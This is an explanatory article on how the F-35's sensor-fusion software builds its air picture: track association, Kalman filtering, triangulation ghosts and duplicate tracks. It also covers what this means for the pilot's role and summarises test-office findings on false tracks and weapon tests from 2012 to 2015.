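# Sensor fusion in the F-35 and the fighter pilot as information manager

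## Background: tracks, fusion and the fighter pilot's job

The F-35 Lightning II is a single-seat stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions for the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy and for allied air forces. It carries a radar, antennas that detect other radars, an infrared targeting camera, six more infrared cameras that together cover every direction, and a communications suite that can also query other aircraft electronically. Software points the sensors, compares their reports and draws the result on a large touchscreen, so the pilot operates most of this equipment less directly than earlier pilots did. Engineers call this sensor fusion, meaning that software combines reports from several sensors and datalinks into one estimate of each object's position, motion and identity.

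The designers did this because the F-35 had to replace several ageing types of aircraft with one single-seat aircraft. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Lockheed Martin, explains that this called for a new way of thinking about what a lone pilot could handle. The pilot now also has to judge how far to believe a picture that a machine has made. In a test flight reported in February 2026, a trained model went further and put its own target identifications on a pilot's display.

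### Combining by hand

To intercept another aircraft, a pilot finds it, closes on it and gets into a position to shoot. In a cockpit with separate displays, such as an older F-16's, each sensor has its own screen and controls. The pilot starts with the radar, choosing where to scan, tilting the antenna, setting the gain (the sensitivity of the receiver) and adjusting how often the display refreshes. Lemons and colleagues write that pilots spent "precious minutes" on this while watching several other displays.

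One of those displays belonged to the radar warning receiver, which showed that another radar was pointing at the jet and roughly from where, so the pilot knew to look outside. The Heritage Foundation (2019) notes that pilots of third- and fourth-generation fighters could defeat an attacking fighter or missile only after they had seen it with their own eyes. A targeting pod showed an infrared image of a small area on another screen. Link 16, the datalink that connects US and allied aircraft, ships and ground stations, supplied another picture.

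No cockpit system established whether contacts on different screens were the same aircraft. The pilot had to work that out, usually while using the radio. Scott McLaren, who flew F-16s before moving to the F-35 in 2010 and had worked for Lockheed Martin since 2016, told the defence writer Robbin Laird in 2018 that every question and answer on the radio disturbs the pilot's mental picture, and that even the best pilots lose pieces of it. Using illustrative figures that nobody had timed, he said an F-16 pilot would need almost all of a ten-minute engagement to build a good picture, while the F-35 presents one in under a minute.

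Michael Skaff, a former F-16 pilot who became the principal engineer for the F-35's pilot interface, describes how each new sensor or datalink in these cockpits arrived with its own control panel, display and separate path from sensor to screen (Skaff, 2013). No pilot would have gone to war without these systems, but managing them left the pilot little time to be a tactician. Adding a second crew member only moved the work to someone else. A weapon systems operator in the two-seat F-15E Strike Eagle told Skaff that he scanned one display for radar, one for electronic warfare and one for the datalink, built a picture in his mind and then described it to his pilot. The four operators in a formation talked to each other until they agreed on one version. Getting good at this took hundreds of hours.

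Skaff recalls that an early attempt to solve this by putting everything on one screen distracted pilots. As a new F-16 pilot, he flew practice fights against aircraft that had just received JTIDS, an early radio system for Link 16. It overlaid every track, friend or foe, on their radar display with its speed, altitude and heading. The opposing pilots stared at the display and forgot the fight outside the canopy. The joke in the debrief was "They died with more SA than anyone", SA being situation awareness. Skaff designed the replacement for that kind of display, so he has an interest in showing its faults. But a fused display could cause the same failure, since a tidy screen can also hold a pilot's attention.

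Skaff also wrote that by 2013 most fourth-generation fighters already matched up some of their sensors' reports automatically. Comparisons like McLaren's, with an F-16 pilot managing separate screens, use the oldest available baseline, and the F-35 would look less remarkable beside a recently upgraded jet.

### What a symbol stands for

A track is the system's running estimate of one object, and the pilot sees it as one symbol. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile aircraft is 40 nautical miles north of an F-35 and the radar's bearing could be off by a degree, which at that distance is about 0.7 nautical miles to either side. The radar measures range well, and the infrared sensor measures bearing precisely but gives no useful range, so combining them gives a good estimate of both. Each track also carries a covariance, the system's estimate of the uncertainty in the track's position and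 velocity. In this example, the covariance shrinks as the infrared measurements come in.

Now a second F-35 detects the same aircraft and sends its report over MADL, the datalink that joins F-35s to each other. The software must either add this report to the existing track or start a new one, a step called association. If the reported position is off by two miles, the software may start a duplicate track, and the pilot sees two hostile symbols for one aircraft. A burst of radar noise can also look enough like an aircraft for the software to create a false track, which shows the pilot a symbol where there is no real object.

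In both cases the pilot sees two enemies where there is one. A duplicate usually sits near the real track and moves with it, which gives the pilot a clue, but a false track can turn up anywhere. The opposite mistake, showing two aircraft flying close together as one symbol, may be the worst because nothing on the screen looks odd.

The fused picture is the single display of all these tracks. Skaff says that on the F-35, red diamonds are foes, green circles are friends and yellow squares are suspects. The shapes differ so that pilots need not rely on colour alone. Combat identification means sorting objects into friend, foe or neutral and working out their type. The software does much of this, partly using a mission data file, a library prepared on the ground that describes the radars and other emitters the jet may meet. A red diamond therefore combines several judgements: that something is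 there, that it is one object, that its position and movement are as shown, and that it belongs to the enemy. Any of them can be wrong while the others are right. Lemons and colleagues describe the first two as a challenge for the designers, who had to make sure that tracks were real and not duplicated.

Pilots often use "SA", short for situation awareness, to mean whatever is on the screen, but researchers use the term in a more demanding sense. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) introduced the field's most widely used model, which has three levels. The first is noticing what is around, such as two aircraft to the north. The second is understanding it, for example that they are fighters guarding a missile site. The third is foreseeing what happens next, for example that they will turn towards the bombers in two minutes. Endsley treats attention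 and working memory as the main limits on situation awareness, so a pilot who is busy tilting an antenna may never get past the first level.

Fusion handles most of the first level and, through identification, part of the second, while the third stays largely with the pilot. Each level depends on the one below, so a false track at the first can lead to a wrong forecast at the third, even if the pilot's reasoning is sound. Pilots who combined displays by hand spent time building the picture, but they also saw where the radar and the warning receiver disagreed. Fusion software has usually settled such disagreements before the pilot looks.

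### Tactician or information manager

Lockheed Martin describes the F-35 pilot as a "tactician". Lemons and colleagues call returning the pilot to that role the driving force behind the whole avionics plan, and Tony Wilson, the company's chief of fighter flight operations, uses the same word in The National Interest's *Sensor Fusion*. The argument is that running sensors used up the pilot's time, and now that software runs them, the pilot can spend that time on tactics. If that is right, a pilot should be able to take in the fused picture on the displays quickly and spend most of the fight deciding where to fly, whom to attack and when to leave. McLaren's ten minutes put numbers on this prediction.

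The other description is "information manager", a pilot whose main work is to judge, filter and act on processed information. Fox News' *Most Advanced Jet Ever Requires New Breed of Pilot* (2015, though its text describes the summer of 2011) compared modern pilots to system administrators. It quoted an Italian pilot, just back from flying the Eurofighter Typhoon over Libya, who said that flying the aircraft had once taken 80 percent of a pilot's effort and now took no more than 20, but that the information could be overwhelming. Lieutenant Colonel Salvatore Ferrara, an Italian officer assigned to the F-35 programme, was less concerned. He thought pilots would need roughly the same traits as before, but would apply them to digital information, where he had applied them to flight mechanics in the F-104. Defense.info's *The Evolution of Military Flight Training* also describes training as shifting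 from stick-and-rudder skills to managing information. On this view, the pilot's attention moves from flying to the display and stays there, because the pilot has to decide which symbols matter, which to doubt and which to pass on.

The two sides disagree partly because Lockheed Martin has in mind a pilot who was busy with sensors, while the Italian pilot has in mind one who was busy flying. Both can be right about which job shrank. They differ about what replaced it, which depends on how much work the fused picture still requires. If pilots can mostly take it at face value, the company's word "tactician" is fair. If they have to weed out duplicates and ask each other which symbols are real, they are managing information. The useful evidence is therefore how long pilots look at the display, whether they go back to a single sensor to check a symbol, how much of the radio traffic is about the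 picture, and what they do when the picture is wrong.

According to Second Line of Defense's *Shaping a Manageable Workload for the Pilot* (2012), a statement of the design team's thinking published on a defence website, the designers began the programme aiming for "low workload". They later changed the goal to "manageable" because low workload was not realistic in a dense target area with modern threats. A tactician would most want the freed-up time in those conditions.

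Fusion is only one reason F-35 pilots have more time for tactics. In *Modernizing 5th Gen Fighter Pilot Training*, Colonel Chris Hubbard, a former F-35 squadron commander who also flew the F-16, explains that a fourth-generation wingman's first priority was to keep the flight lead in sight. At one or two miles' separation, the biggest danger was often a collision with a friendly aircraft, and everything else, including the sensors, came second. F-35 wingmen fly tens of miles apart and hold formation by their sensors, so they no longer have to keep the lead in sight. Easier flight controls also freed attention, as the Italian pilot said of the Typhoon. Neither Hubbard nor McLaren tries to measure how much of the gain came from fusion.

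Hubbard says wingmen now spend the time on decisions that flight leads used to make, some of which affect the whole force. That sounds like a tactician's job, but he also lists processing the battlespace and passing critical information to others among their duties, which sounds more like managing information. Quite possibly the same pilot does both jobs, in proportions that change from minute to minute.

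### Versions, tests and witnesses

Judgements about the F-35's picture, favourable or critical, go out of date because the software keeps changing. Lockheed Martin built up the software in blocks, starting with flight control and essential systems and adding combat functions later. The Marine Corps declared the jet ready for combat in 2015 with Block 2B. Block 3i put much the same functions on newer computers. Block 3F completed the original development, and Block 4 is the modernisation that follows it.

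Two kinds of testing produce most of the official findings. Developmental testing checks whether the aircraft meets its specification. The programme runs it, with the manufacturer closely involved. For example, *The View from Pax River* (Second Line of Defense, 2011), which covers the test force at the Navy's Patuxent River base in Maryland, includes an interview with a Lockheed Martin engineer who was one of the force's leads. Operational testing checks whether ordinary service crews can carry out their missions with the aircraft in conditions close to combat.

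Lemons and colleagues report that developmental test pilots joined the final laboratory sessions and learned where the software might fall short. This made the flight tests more efficient. But those pilots also took off knowing which faults to expect, so their reactions to the fused picture are a poor guide to what a squadron pilot will do when an unexpected symbol appears.

The Pentagon test office (formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E) oversees operational testing independently of the programme and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Its annual reports are rarely favourable. The chapter for fiscal 2011, DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, recorded very limited flight testing of the mission software that year and warned that a growing overlap between the development and testing of successive blocks was adding risk. The office's staff can see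 classified results and have no commercial interest in the aircraft. But their job is to look for faults, the public sees only the unclassified part of their findings, and the version they criticise may be close to being replaced by the time the report is published.

The manufacturer's engineers know the most about how the software works, but they publish only what the release reviewers allow. Lemons and colleagues explain the design in some detail and give no rate for false or duplicate tracks. They cite a 20:1 kill ratio at Red Flag 17-1, a large US Air Force exercise, but their source is a news website reporting what the Air Force said. Even if the ratio is exact, it reflects stealth, missiles, tactics and training as well as fusion, so it doesn't measure the quality of the fused picture.

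Only pilots can describe what using the picture is like, but those who speak in public are a selected group. McLaren and Wilson worked for Lockheed Martin when they spoke. The company also publishes praise from serving officers on its own site, where an officer with doubts is unlikely to appear. Hubbard's article carries a disclaimer that the views are his own, which makes him a better witness than most, though he was writing about training and had little reason to list the display's faults. None of them can discuss classified performance.

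Much of this carries over into press accounts, because reporters depend on the same people for access. After a simulator session supervised by a Lockheed Martin test pilot, the Fox News writer was impressed by how easy the jet was to fly. Reporters can, however, protect a source. The pilot in that article who called the information overwhelming spoke anonymously, though he had just been flying a Typhoon, not an F-35.

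## From 2001: how the fusion software builds the picture

Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 in October 2001. In September 2003, the mission software was still in early development. Jon Waldrop, the company's director of international programmes, told Aviation Today that month that the software would sift the sensor data, fuse it and present it so that the right course of action would be "inherently obvious" to the pilot.

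In 2003 the designers wanted the software to help pilots choose what to do as well as see the situation. A display can clearly show two hostile fighters to the north, but the pilot still has to weigh fuel, missiles and the bombers coming up behind. The designers planned four modules, called planners, for search, attack, avoidance and denial, which would all work on the fused data at once and produce plans of action. To find a column of tanks, the search planner would take the last sighting, the roads, the terrain and the vehicles' speed, and map every place the column could have reached. The attack planner would then work out a route in and a position for each wingman. The details were far from settled, and Lockheed Martin intended to use simulator sessions to find out which jobs pilots did well and which it should leave to the computer.

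All of this depended on fusion, because a planner that starts from a false track plans an attack on a target that does not exist. Lieutenant Colonel Jim Baker, who led the programme's mission systems work for the Air Force, said the programme had listed fusion as a programme-level risk, so senior officials would follow its progress. Robert Thompson of Northrop Grumman, the company that built the radar, said the government "pushed on Lockheed to start fusion flying early".

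The flights began more than three years before the first F-35 flew. Lockheed Martin announced them in October 2003 as a nine-month programme in two phases. Northrop Grumman installed a version of the radar and a version of the targeting camera in a BAC 1-11, an old British airliner that it used as a flying laboratory. The camera first flew on 18 August and could see the target aircraft, a small business jet, from more than 30 nautical miles. The radar followed on 4 September. In the second phase, due to start that November, engineers would connect the sensors to the fusion software and try to track several F/A-18s flying realistic missions. They would then use the recordings to check the ground simulations used to develop the fusion algorithms, in time for a design review in autumn 2004.

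These flights could show whether software on one aircraft merged radar and camera data correctly, but they showed little about the problems that later proved hard. The infrared cameras that cover every direction went along on most flights, but only to collect images separately, and with a single test aircraft nobody could try to merge the views of four jets. Lemons and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the amount and detail of the data arriving from other F-35s had been one of the largest challenges for the fusion design. Officials had also assumed that ground laboratories and a converted Boeing 737 would do most of the mission-system testing, according to Colonel Roderick Cregier, the F-35 programme director at Edwards Air Force Base. Aviation Week's *Patching The F-35's Data Fusion Gap* (2015) explains that the original plan gave this work a single F-35, and that the programme had to add more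 after a restructuring in 2011.

### How a report becomes a track

The 2018 paper by Lemons and colleagues gives the order of the steps in the finished engine, but not the formulas or the settings.

The fusion software receives reports from five onboard systems. The radar measures range better than direction. In SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* (2012), Michael Skaff's team at Lockheed Martin put its coverage at about 10,000 of the 41,000 square degrees in a full sphere. The six fixed infrared cameras cover the whole sphere but measure only direction. The targeting camera shows a small area in much more detail. The electronic warfare system detects signals from other radars, measures the direction they come from and compares their pulses with the mission data file to identify each type of radar. The communications suite can send a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer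 automatically. The two datalinks, MADL and Link 16, add reports from outside the aircraft.

The software has separate modules for objects in the air and objects on the surface. A report that could belong to either, such as one about a helicopter near the ground, goes to both.

The next step, association, is hard because most detections don't identify the target they came from. *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (Bath, 2002), a tutorial by an engineer who spent years on the Navy's system for sharing radar data between ships, calls detections "anonymous" because, to a first approximation, they all look alike whatever their target. The standard method it explains therefore relies mainly on position. The software projects each existing track forward to the time of the new report and checks whether the two positions are close enough, given the uncertainty in both. Nobody outside the programme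 can say how closely the F-35 follows this method, but the method's steps match those that Lemons and colleagues list.

If the report belongs to a track, the software updates that track. The classic tool for this is the Kalman filter, a rule for mixing a prediction with a measurement according to how much each deserves belief. Along a single direction the rule is short:

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

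The gain, K, equals P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Variance is the square of the error, and "error" here means one standard deviation, so about two thirds of readings fall within it. Suppose the prediction has an error of 100 m and the measurement an error of 50 m. Then K is 10,000 / 12,500, or 0.8, so the track moves four fifths of the way to the measurement, and its error falls to about 45 m. Each track's covariance extends the same idea to position and velocity in all directions.

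Between reports the error grows again, because the object may turn. An aircraft that starts a 1 g turn (one that pushes it sideways as hard as gravity pulls it down) just after a report will be about 20 m from its predicted position after two seconds and about 700 m from it after twelve. Bath compares a network that updates its tracks every 2 seconds with one that updates them every 12. In the slower network, a track may have to rely on prediction for 14 seconds, and its region of uncertainty is three to five times larger, depending on how accurate the sensors are.

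The F-35's software also estimates identity. Lemons and colleagues list three parts, each with a degree of confidence: affiliation (such as friend or foe), class, and type (the particular model of aircraft).

### Sending a sensor to fill a gap

About once a second, the software ranks the tracks by priority and checks each one against the accuracy and completeness it needs. The engineers call any shortfall, such as a missing range or identity, a system track information need. A module called the sensor schedule picks a sensor and a mode to meet these needs, while reserving some sensor time to search for objects not yet tracked. The software then associates the new measurements with tracks and improves its estimates, and the next check finds a different set of gaps.

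In a typical sequence described by Skaff's team, an infrared camera detects something and the software starts a track with a direction but no range. The software then points the radar along that line to get the range. If the detected aircraft later leaves the radar's view, the cameras keep the track going until the radar or another sensor can pick it up again. The pilot does none of this, whereas in an older jet the pilot would have had to notice the infrared contact, steer the radar towards it and remember it when it left the radar's view.

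The radar can switch this quickly because its beam moves electronically. The beam jumps from one point to another in millionths of a second, and the 2003 article put the maximum at about 15 looks a second at a single target. But the radar has to divide its looks among all its tracks and the search for new ones. An enemy can also detect each transmission, so the designers wanted the targeting camera to be able to measure range with the radar off.

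The software divides limited sensor time and processing among targets, which affects what the pilot sees. Thomas Frey, Lockheed Martin's chief scientist for information fusion and one of Lemons's co-authors, described the priorities at an aerospace conference in Atlanta in June 2018. According to Aviation Today's report of the talk, a nearby target automatically gets more of both than a distant one because the pilot will soon have to make a decision about it. Pilots can also ask for more information on a particular target. A distant track may be vague only because the software has given it little sensor time and processing. F-35 pilots have a less direct way of knowing which parts of the sky the radar has neglected than pilots who pointed the radar by hand.

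### Thirty-five aircraft

In Frey's example in Atlanta, 35 aircraft are near one F-35. The infrared sensors pick up all 35, but can measure only the direction of each one and can't tell friend from foe. The electronic warfare system picks up 22. The radar gives a clear picture of the six inside its field of view. The software combines all this with data from other aircraft and from the ground, and shows the pilot where all 35 are and which are hostile. It also gives a percentage confidence for each finding.

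The example is meant to show how much the software achieves, but it also shows how little evidence there is for some of the aircraft. The F-35's own radar has no range for 29 of the 35. Between 7 and 13 aircraft appear only as heat in a certain direction, depending on how many of the radar's six are also among the electronic warfare system's 22. The software needs data from elsewhere to place those on a map.

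Much of the help comes from triangulation. If two F-35s each measure a direction to the same aircraft, it must be near the point where the lines cross. The estimate is more accurate when the jets are farther apart. Suppose an aircraft is 60 km away and each jet measures direction to within 0.05 degrees. If the jets fly 20 km apart, they can find its range to within about 220 m. If they fly 2 km apart, the lines are nearly parallel and the error is ten times as large, about 2.2 km. The wide formations that free F-35 wingmen from watching their leader therefore also make triangulation more accurate.

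However, triangulation has a well-known problem with false positions, called ghosts. If two jets each see three aircraft as three lines, the two sets of lines can cross at nine points, but only three of those points have an aircraft on them. The other six are ghosts. With 13 aircraft, there could be 169 crossings, 156 of them empty. Software can remove ghosts by adding a third jet's view, pointing a radar at the crossing, or waiting to see which points move like real aircraft. Until then, it may show a false track that two sensors appear to confirm.

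Frey presented a case in which everything works, and Aviation Today's report of the talk has no figure for how often the finished picture of 35 contains an error. Mitchell and Schuck are more cautious in *An Open Architecture for Data Fusion* (2024), although they also work for Lockheed Martin. Using a fifth-generation fighter as their example, they say engineers have to tune every practical fusion engine to particular sensors and kinds of target. Such an engine may do extremely well on the cases it was tuned for and do badly or fail completely on others. They are arguing for a system that combines several engines, so they have a reason to stress the limits of a single one. But their point also applies to the loop described above, because somebody has to choose each of its thresholds and priorities with some expected battle in mind.

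### A textbook example: one aircraft, two symbols

The real algorithms are unpublished, so the following example uses a standard textbook method and invented sensors. It covers only sideways position, across the line of sight.

A hostile aircraft is 60 km away. The radar's direction error is 0.5 degrees, which at that distance is about 524 m to either side. The infrared sensor's error is 0.05 degrees, or about 52 m. To combine them, the software weights each by the inverse of its variance, and the error σ of the result follows from

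1/σ² = 1/524² + 1/52²

which gives σ ≈ 52 m. The fused track is barely better sideways than the infrared sensor alone, because the radar gets only about 1 percent of the weight. If the radar placed the aircraft 300 m to the right of where the infrared sensor placed it, the fused position would shift by 3 m. What the radar adds is range. Bath says that a modern radar can easily measure range to about 20 feet, or 6 m. With both sensors the software can place the aircraft in a patch roughly 6 m deep and 52 m to either side, which neither sensor could do alone.

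A second F-35 flying near the first also tracks this aircraft and sends its track over MADL. The sideways error of that track is 80 m, while the first jet's is still 52 m. If both tracks describe the same aircraft, the gap between them should be random, with a standard deviation of √(80² + 52²), or about 95 m. A common test accepts a match if the gap is less than 2.58 standard deviations, here 246 m, because 99 percent of true matches fall within that limit.

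Now suppose that one jet's sensors point 0.3 degrees away from the direction its software assumes. A slightly crooked mounting could cause this, or an error in the jet's own heading. At 60 km, it shifts every position the jet reports by 314 m. Clock errors have a similar effect, since an aircraft flying at 300 m a second appears 300 m out of place if the time on a report is one second wrong. The misalignment is undetected, so neither the 80 m nor the 52 m includes it. Even if the random errors cancel, the two tracks are 314 m apart, which is 3.3 standard deviations. They fail the test, so the software keeps both, and each pilot sees two hostile symbols for one aircraft.

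If the engineers suspect a misalignment of up to 0.3 degrees, they can remove the duplicate by adding 314 m to the limit, which raises it to 560 m. But the wider limit can also cause the software to merge two real aircraft into one symbol, for example if the enemy aircraft has a wingman and the second F-35 reports him 500 m from the first track.

| Test | Largest gap accepted | Same aircraft, reported 314 m away | Second aircraft, reported 500 m away |
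|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent test | 246 m | Wrongly split into two symbols | Correctly kept separate |
| Test widened for misalignment | 560 m | Correctly merged | Wrongly merged into one symbol |

A limit of 400 m would get both cases right, but choosing it requires knowing how large the misalignment is today and how far apart the enemy aircraft are flying, and the software has neither figure. If the second aircraft were only 200 m from the first, no single limit would work, because the gap caused by the misalignment would be larger than the gap between two real aircraft. Misalignment can also push reports together. If the second aircraft were 500 m from the first and misalignment moved its report 314 m towards the first track, the gap would shrink to 186 m and even the strict test would merge them.

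The result also depends on how the software tests for a match. Bath describes a looser test, in which a report is a candidate for a track if the two regions of uncertainty overlap at all. With these numbers the regions extend 134 m and 206 m, 340 m in total, so they would just overlap and the software could still match the tracks. The duplicate would appear only once the misalignment passed about 0.32 degrees. A small change to the rule or the hardware can therefore make a symbol appear or vanish when nothing in the sky has changed, which would puzzle a pilot who had flown with the previous version.

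Bath thinks that the mistakes caused by loose tests are more dangerous. When two aircraft come close together, their tracks can swap detections, so that the symbol marked hostile ends up on the friendly aircraft. A missile fired at that symbol would then fly towards the friendly aircraft, and the real enemy would escape. Duplicates mostly waste missiles, because someone may launch two salvos where one would do, and an F-35 carries few. Bath says that duplicates also undermine operators' confidence in the whole air picture, because operators often know from another source that only one aircraft is there. A merged track does less damage to confidence, mainly because the operator may never find out.

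Judging the software only by pilots' complaints would therefore mislead engineers. Pilots notice duplicates and report them, and engineers can loosen the test until the complaints stop, but this causes more errors that nobody sees. It is better to address the cause. The software can compare the positions of several aircraft that both jets see, work out the constant shift between the two sets and subtract it. It can also keep the uncertainty small with more frequent measurements, which Bath calls the best approach, because a smaller region is less likely to take in a neighbour's detections and leaves designers less tempted to make the test too strict. But Mitchell and Schuck repeat an old rule of the field, that later processing cannot fix errors made earlier. If nobody has measured the misalignment, even a cleverer test can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

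### Why an F-35 keeps its conclusions to itself

Frey called second-hand information "rumors". His engineers divide data into tiers. Tier 1 is what a jet has measured with its own sensors. Tier 3 is the finished picture, which combines those measurements with everything the jet has received from others. Each F-35 shows Tier 3 to its own pilot but sends out only Tier 1.

If jets sent each other their fused pictures, a jet could mistake its own earlier measurement for a new one. Suppose jet A measures an aircraft's position with an error of 100 m and sends the measurement to jet B, which has not detected the aircraft. B adds it to its picture. If B then sent out that picture, A would receive a report of an aircraft at that position with an error of 100 m, and could treat it as a second measurement. Averaging two independent measurements divides the error by √2, so A's software would now calculate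 an error of 71 m. The calculated error would fall to 58 m after a second round trip and 50 m after a third, although no jet had measured the aircraft again.

A covariance that is too small can also cause duplicate tracks. With the correct error of 100 m, the 99 percent region reaches 258 m to each side. With the false figure of 71 m, it reaches only about 182 m, and the real aircraft will be outside it about 7 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Good new measurements then fail the test more often and may start a second track for the same aircraft. Bath points out more generally that a more accurate track is of little use for matching unless the software also has a correct estimate of its accuracy.

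Sharing first-hand data has other advantages. Each jet can process the data to suit its own position, since a target that is urgent for one pilot may not matter to another 30 km away. Bath adds that measurements take less data to send than tracks. A full position measurement takes 6 numbers, while a full track takes 33, because the sender has to describe how the errors in position and velocity depend on each other and how far the track may lag behind a turn. Sharing measurements also helps jets track turning targets. Pooling measurements from two similar radars doubles the update rate and cuts the lag to a quarter, while pooling their finished tracks does not reduce the lag.

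Public accounts disagree about what data the jets send each other. Skaff's account, as reported in SLDinfo's 2012 article, is that an F-35 shares "fused tracks" and that all the F-35 pilots see the same picture. Lemons and colleagues say that MADL carries the state and covariance of each track, features that help identify it, and passive radio data. Frey says that jets send only what they have measured themselves. The last two can both be true if a jet sends tracks built only from its own sensors. The receiving software would still have to avoid treating each new version of a track as entirely new data, because it contains most of the measurements in the version before. Counting those measurements twice would be a milder form of the same error. Skaff may have been describing an earlier design, or simplifying for a general audience. Frey was responsible for fusion and spoke six years later,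 so his version is probably the better guide to the finished software.

If Frey is right, each jet has to arrive at "the same picture" separately, by running its own association tests on its own mix of data. A lost message, or a gap that is just under the limit on one jet and just over it on another, can leave one pilot with one symbol and his wingman with two. Bath calculates that radio losses remain the main limit on a radar network's tracking until the network loses no more than about one message in a hundred, and preferably one in a thousand. In 2015 a programme official described the goal to Aviation Week as "one and only one symbol" on each aircraft's display for each target. The jets did not always manage this in flight tests at the time. Data from other jets fills gaps, but each extra source brings its own misalignment, and Lieutenant Colonel Andrew Allen, who directed the test force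 at Edwards, said that the team still had to find the "sweet spot" of how much to let in.

The rule about first-hand data cannot cover Link 16, where most of the participants are not F-35s. The units on that network agree which of them has the best track of an object, and only that unit reports it. This saves capacity and prevents some duplication, but according to Bath the report gives the track's accuracy only as a single coarse index, so an F-35 has only a rough idea of how far to trust it. Sending data from an F-35 is awkward too. Greg Lemons told Aviation Today that the standard allows so much leeway that data which looks correct to the sender can confuse the receiver's software, so his team had flown with a receiving terminal to see what other aircraft would get. Shared data has to be good enough to aim weapons as well as to display. Frey said that in tests pilots had successfully fired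 missiles using only target data from other aircraft.

### What the pilot sees and can still check

The picture appears on a touchscreen 8 inches high and 20 inches wide. Pilots can divide the screen into windows and rearrange them. Its two halves have separate computers and power supplies, so if one fails, the other still shows everything the pilot needs. The version planned in 2003 used projectors with arc lamps. Lemons and colleagues report that its contrast and resolution were too poor for the symbols to be easy to read, and that pilots kept it at full brightness on every daytime flight, which wore out the lamps. The programme replaced it with a liquid crystal screen.

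The helmet shows part of the same picture on its visor, replacing the head-up display that older fighters have above the instrument panel. A tracker measures where the pilot's head is pointing, so the computer can draw a symbol over the real object. If the infrared cameras detect a missile launch, the software calls out the missile's direction, puts a symbol around it on the visor, and marks the launch point on the main screen. The pilot can also look through the cameras, even straight down through the floor.

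The helmet therefore gives the pilot a way to check the software at short range. If a symbol lines up with a visible aircraft, the track is real, and if there are two symbols and only one aircraft, the pilot has found a duplicate. At 60 km the pilot can't see the aircraft and has to rely on the sensors.

A pilot who doubts a symbol on the display can check whether a single sensor, such as the radar, supports it. SLDinfo's article explains that the designers added this option for test pilots, who needed to examine one sensor at a time, because of concern that the fusion software would make this difficult by bringing in the others. When the pilot selects a sensor, the software passes only that sensor's tracks to the display, somewhat like the separate displays in older cockpits. The pilot can also take manual control of the targeting camera and look at the spot.

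These checks have limits. Even a single sensor's track comes from software that has already filtered the raw signal. If the radar shows nothing, the aircraft may be absent, outside the radar's field of view, or hard for a radar to detect, which is why the software used infrared. In Frey's example, 29 of the 35 symbols would disappear if the pilot selected the F-35's own radar, though all of them stood for real aircraft. The check also takes up seconds and attention that fusion was supposed to save.

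The F-35 also has a "rules of engagement" assistant, which goes slightly beyond showing a picture. Lemons and colleagues describe it in a single sentence. Rules of engagement are the conditions under which a pilot may fire, and they usually require a certain standard of identification. The pilot programs a rule into the assistant, and the software checks each track against it and reports when the evidence and confidence are enough to declare the target's identity. For example, a rule might require that an aircraft has not answered the friendly challenge and that the electronic warfare system has recognised its radar as an enemy type. The assistant is much more modest than the planners of 2003, which were to propose routes and positions.

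Even so, the assistant can be no more reliable than the tracks it uses. If the software swaps the detections of two aircraft, it may attach the enemy's radar signal to the friendly aircraft's position, and the friendly aircraft will then meet the rule. Double counting would be as harmful here as it is for position. Suppose, in another textbook case, that the pilot requires 90 percent confidence that a target is hostile, and that the software starts at even odds. A sensor reading that is four times as likely from an enemy as from a friend raises the confidence to 80 percent, which is still too low. A second, independent reading of the same strength raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent, and the assistant reports that the target meets the rule. If the second reading is only the first one relayed by another aircraft, the confidence should still be 80 percent, but the assistant will make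 the same report.

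## 2012–2018: false tracks, duplicate tracks and what pilots did about them

A rules-of-engagement assistant needs tracks that stand for real aircraft, but before 2018 the F-35 often showed its pilots false ones. The programme adopted a new schedule in 2012, and in February 2013 test pilots began flying Block 2B, the first software meant for combat. Much of what the public knows about errors in the F-35's picture comes from the Pentagon test office's annual reports, which draw on flight-test results and the deficiency reports that test teams and squadrons file when something doesn't work.

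### False tracks from the infrared cameras

DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* for fiscal 2014 reported "high false-alarm rates and false target tracks, and poor stability performance" in the Distributed Aperture System, the jet's six fixed infrared cameras, even with later software. It also called fusion "still deficient", both for data from the jet's own sensors and for data from outside. The software build that test pilots had been flying since June did start up more reliably and fail less often in the air, though.

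The office gave no cause for the false tracks. Some of the difficulty comes from the amount of data the cameras produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera has a million pixels, takes 30 images a second and mistakes noise for a target once in every billion pixel readings. It would produce 108 false detections an hour, and six cameras would produce about 650. The usual remedy is to wait until something appears in the same place in several consecutive images. Random noise almost never does so three times in a row, even when the detector is set to be much more sensitive.

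But sunlight on water or a hot chimney appears in every image, so waiting for a third image doesn't help. The software has to work out that the bright spot is fixed to the ground, or ask another sensor. Waiting also takes time, and the same cameras watch for missile launches. A threshold high enough to stop every false alarm would delay some real warnings. If the threshold is low, a pilot may break off an attack to dodge a missile that nobody fired, and after a few false alarms may react more slowly to a real missile.

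Ground laboratories were poorly suited to finding such faults because, as the test office later explained, they could not reproduce the infrared and radar clutter of a real landscape or the way hills reflect signals from enemy radars. A software build could therefore work well in the laboratory and produce false tracks on its first flight over a desert range.

In August 2014, test teams also found a fault in the jet's own navigation, which stopped all weapon tests until engineers confirmed a fix in October. DOT&E didn't link this fault to false or duplicate tracks, but errors in a jet's own position or heading are a known cause of duplicates.

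### Twelve weapon tests

For much of the development, engineers tested the mission systems one part at a time. The test office said these tests were designed to show that each part met the contract, so a radar could pass while other systems were switched off or not yet working. But in the weapon tests, a pilot had to find, identify, track and hit a target with all the necessary systems working together. The programme planned 15 of these tests for Block 2B and completed 12 between October 2013 and February 2015, nine with missiles and three with bombs.

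Engineers in the control room had to help the pilot find, identify or attack the target in 11 of the 12 tests, according to DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* for fiscal 2015. The programme also made three of those 11 scenarios easier, along with the twelfth, so none of the tests showed a pilot completing the original task using only the jet's own picture. DOT&E blamed faults in fusion, the radar, the passive sensors, the system that queries friendly aircraft, the targeting camera and the navigation model. Datalink faults also delayed some of the tests.

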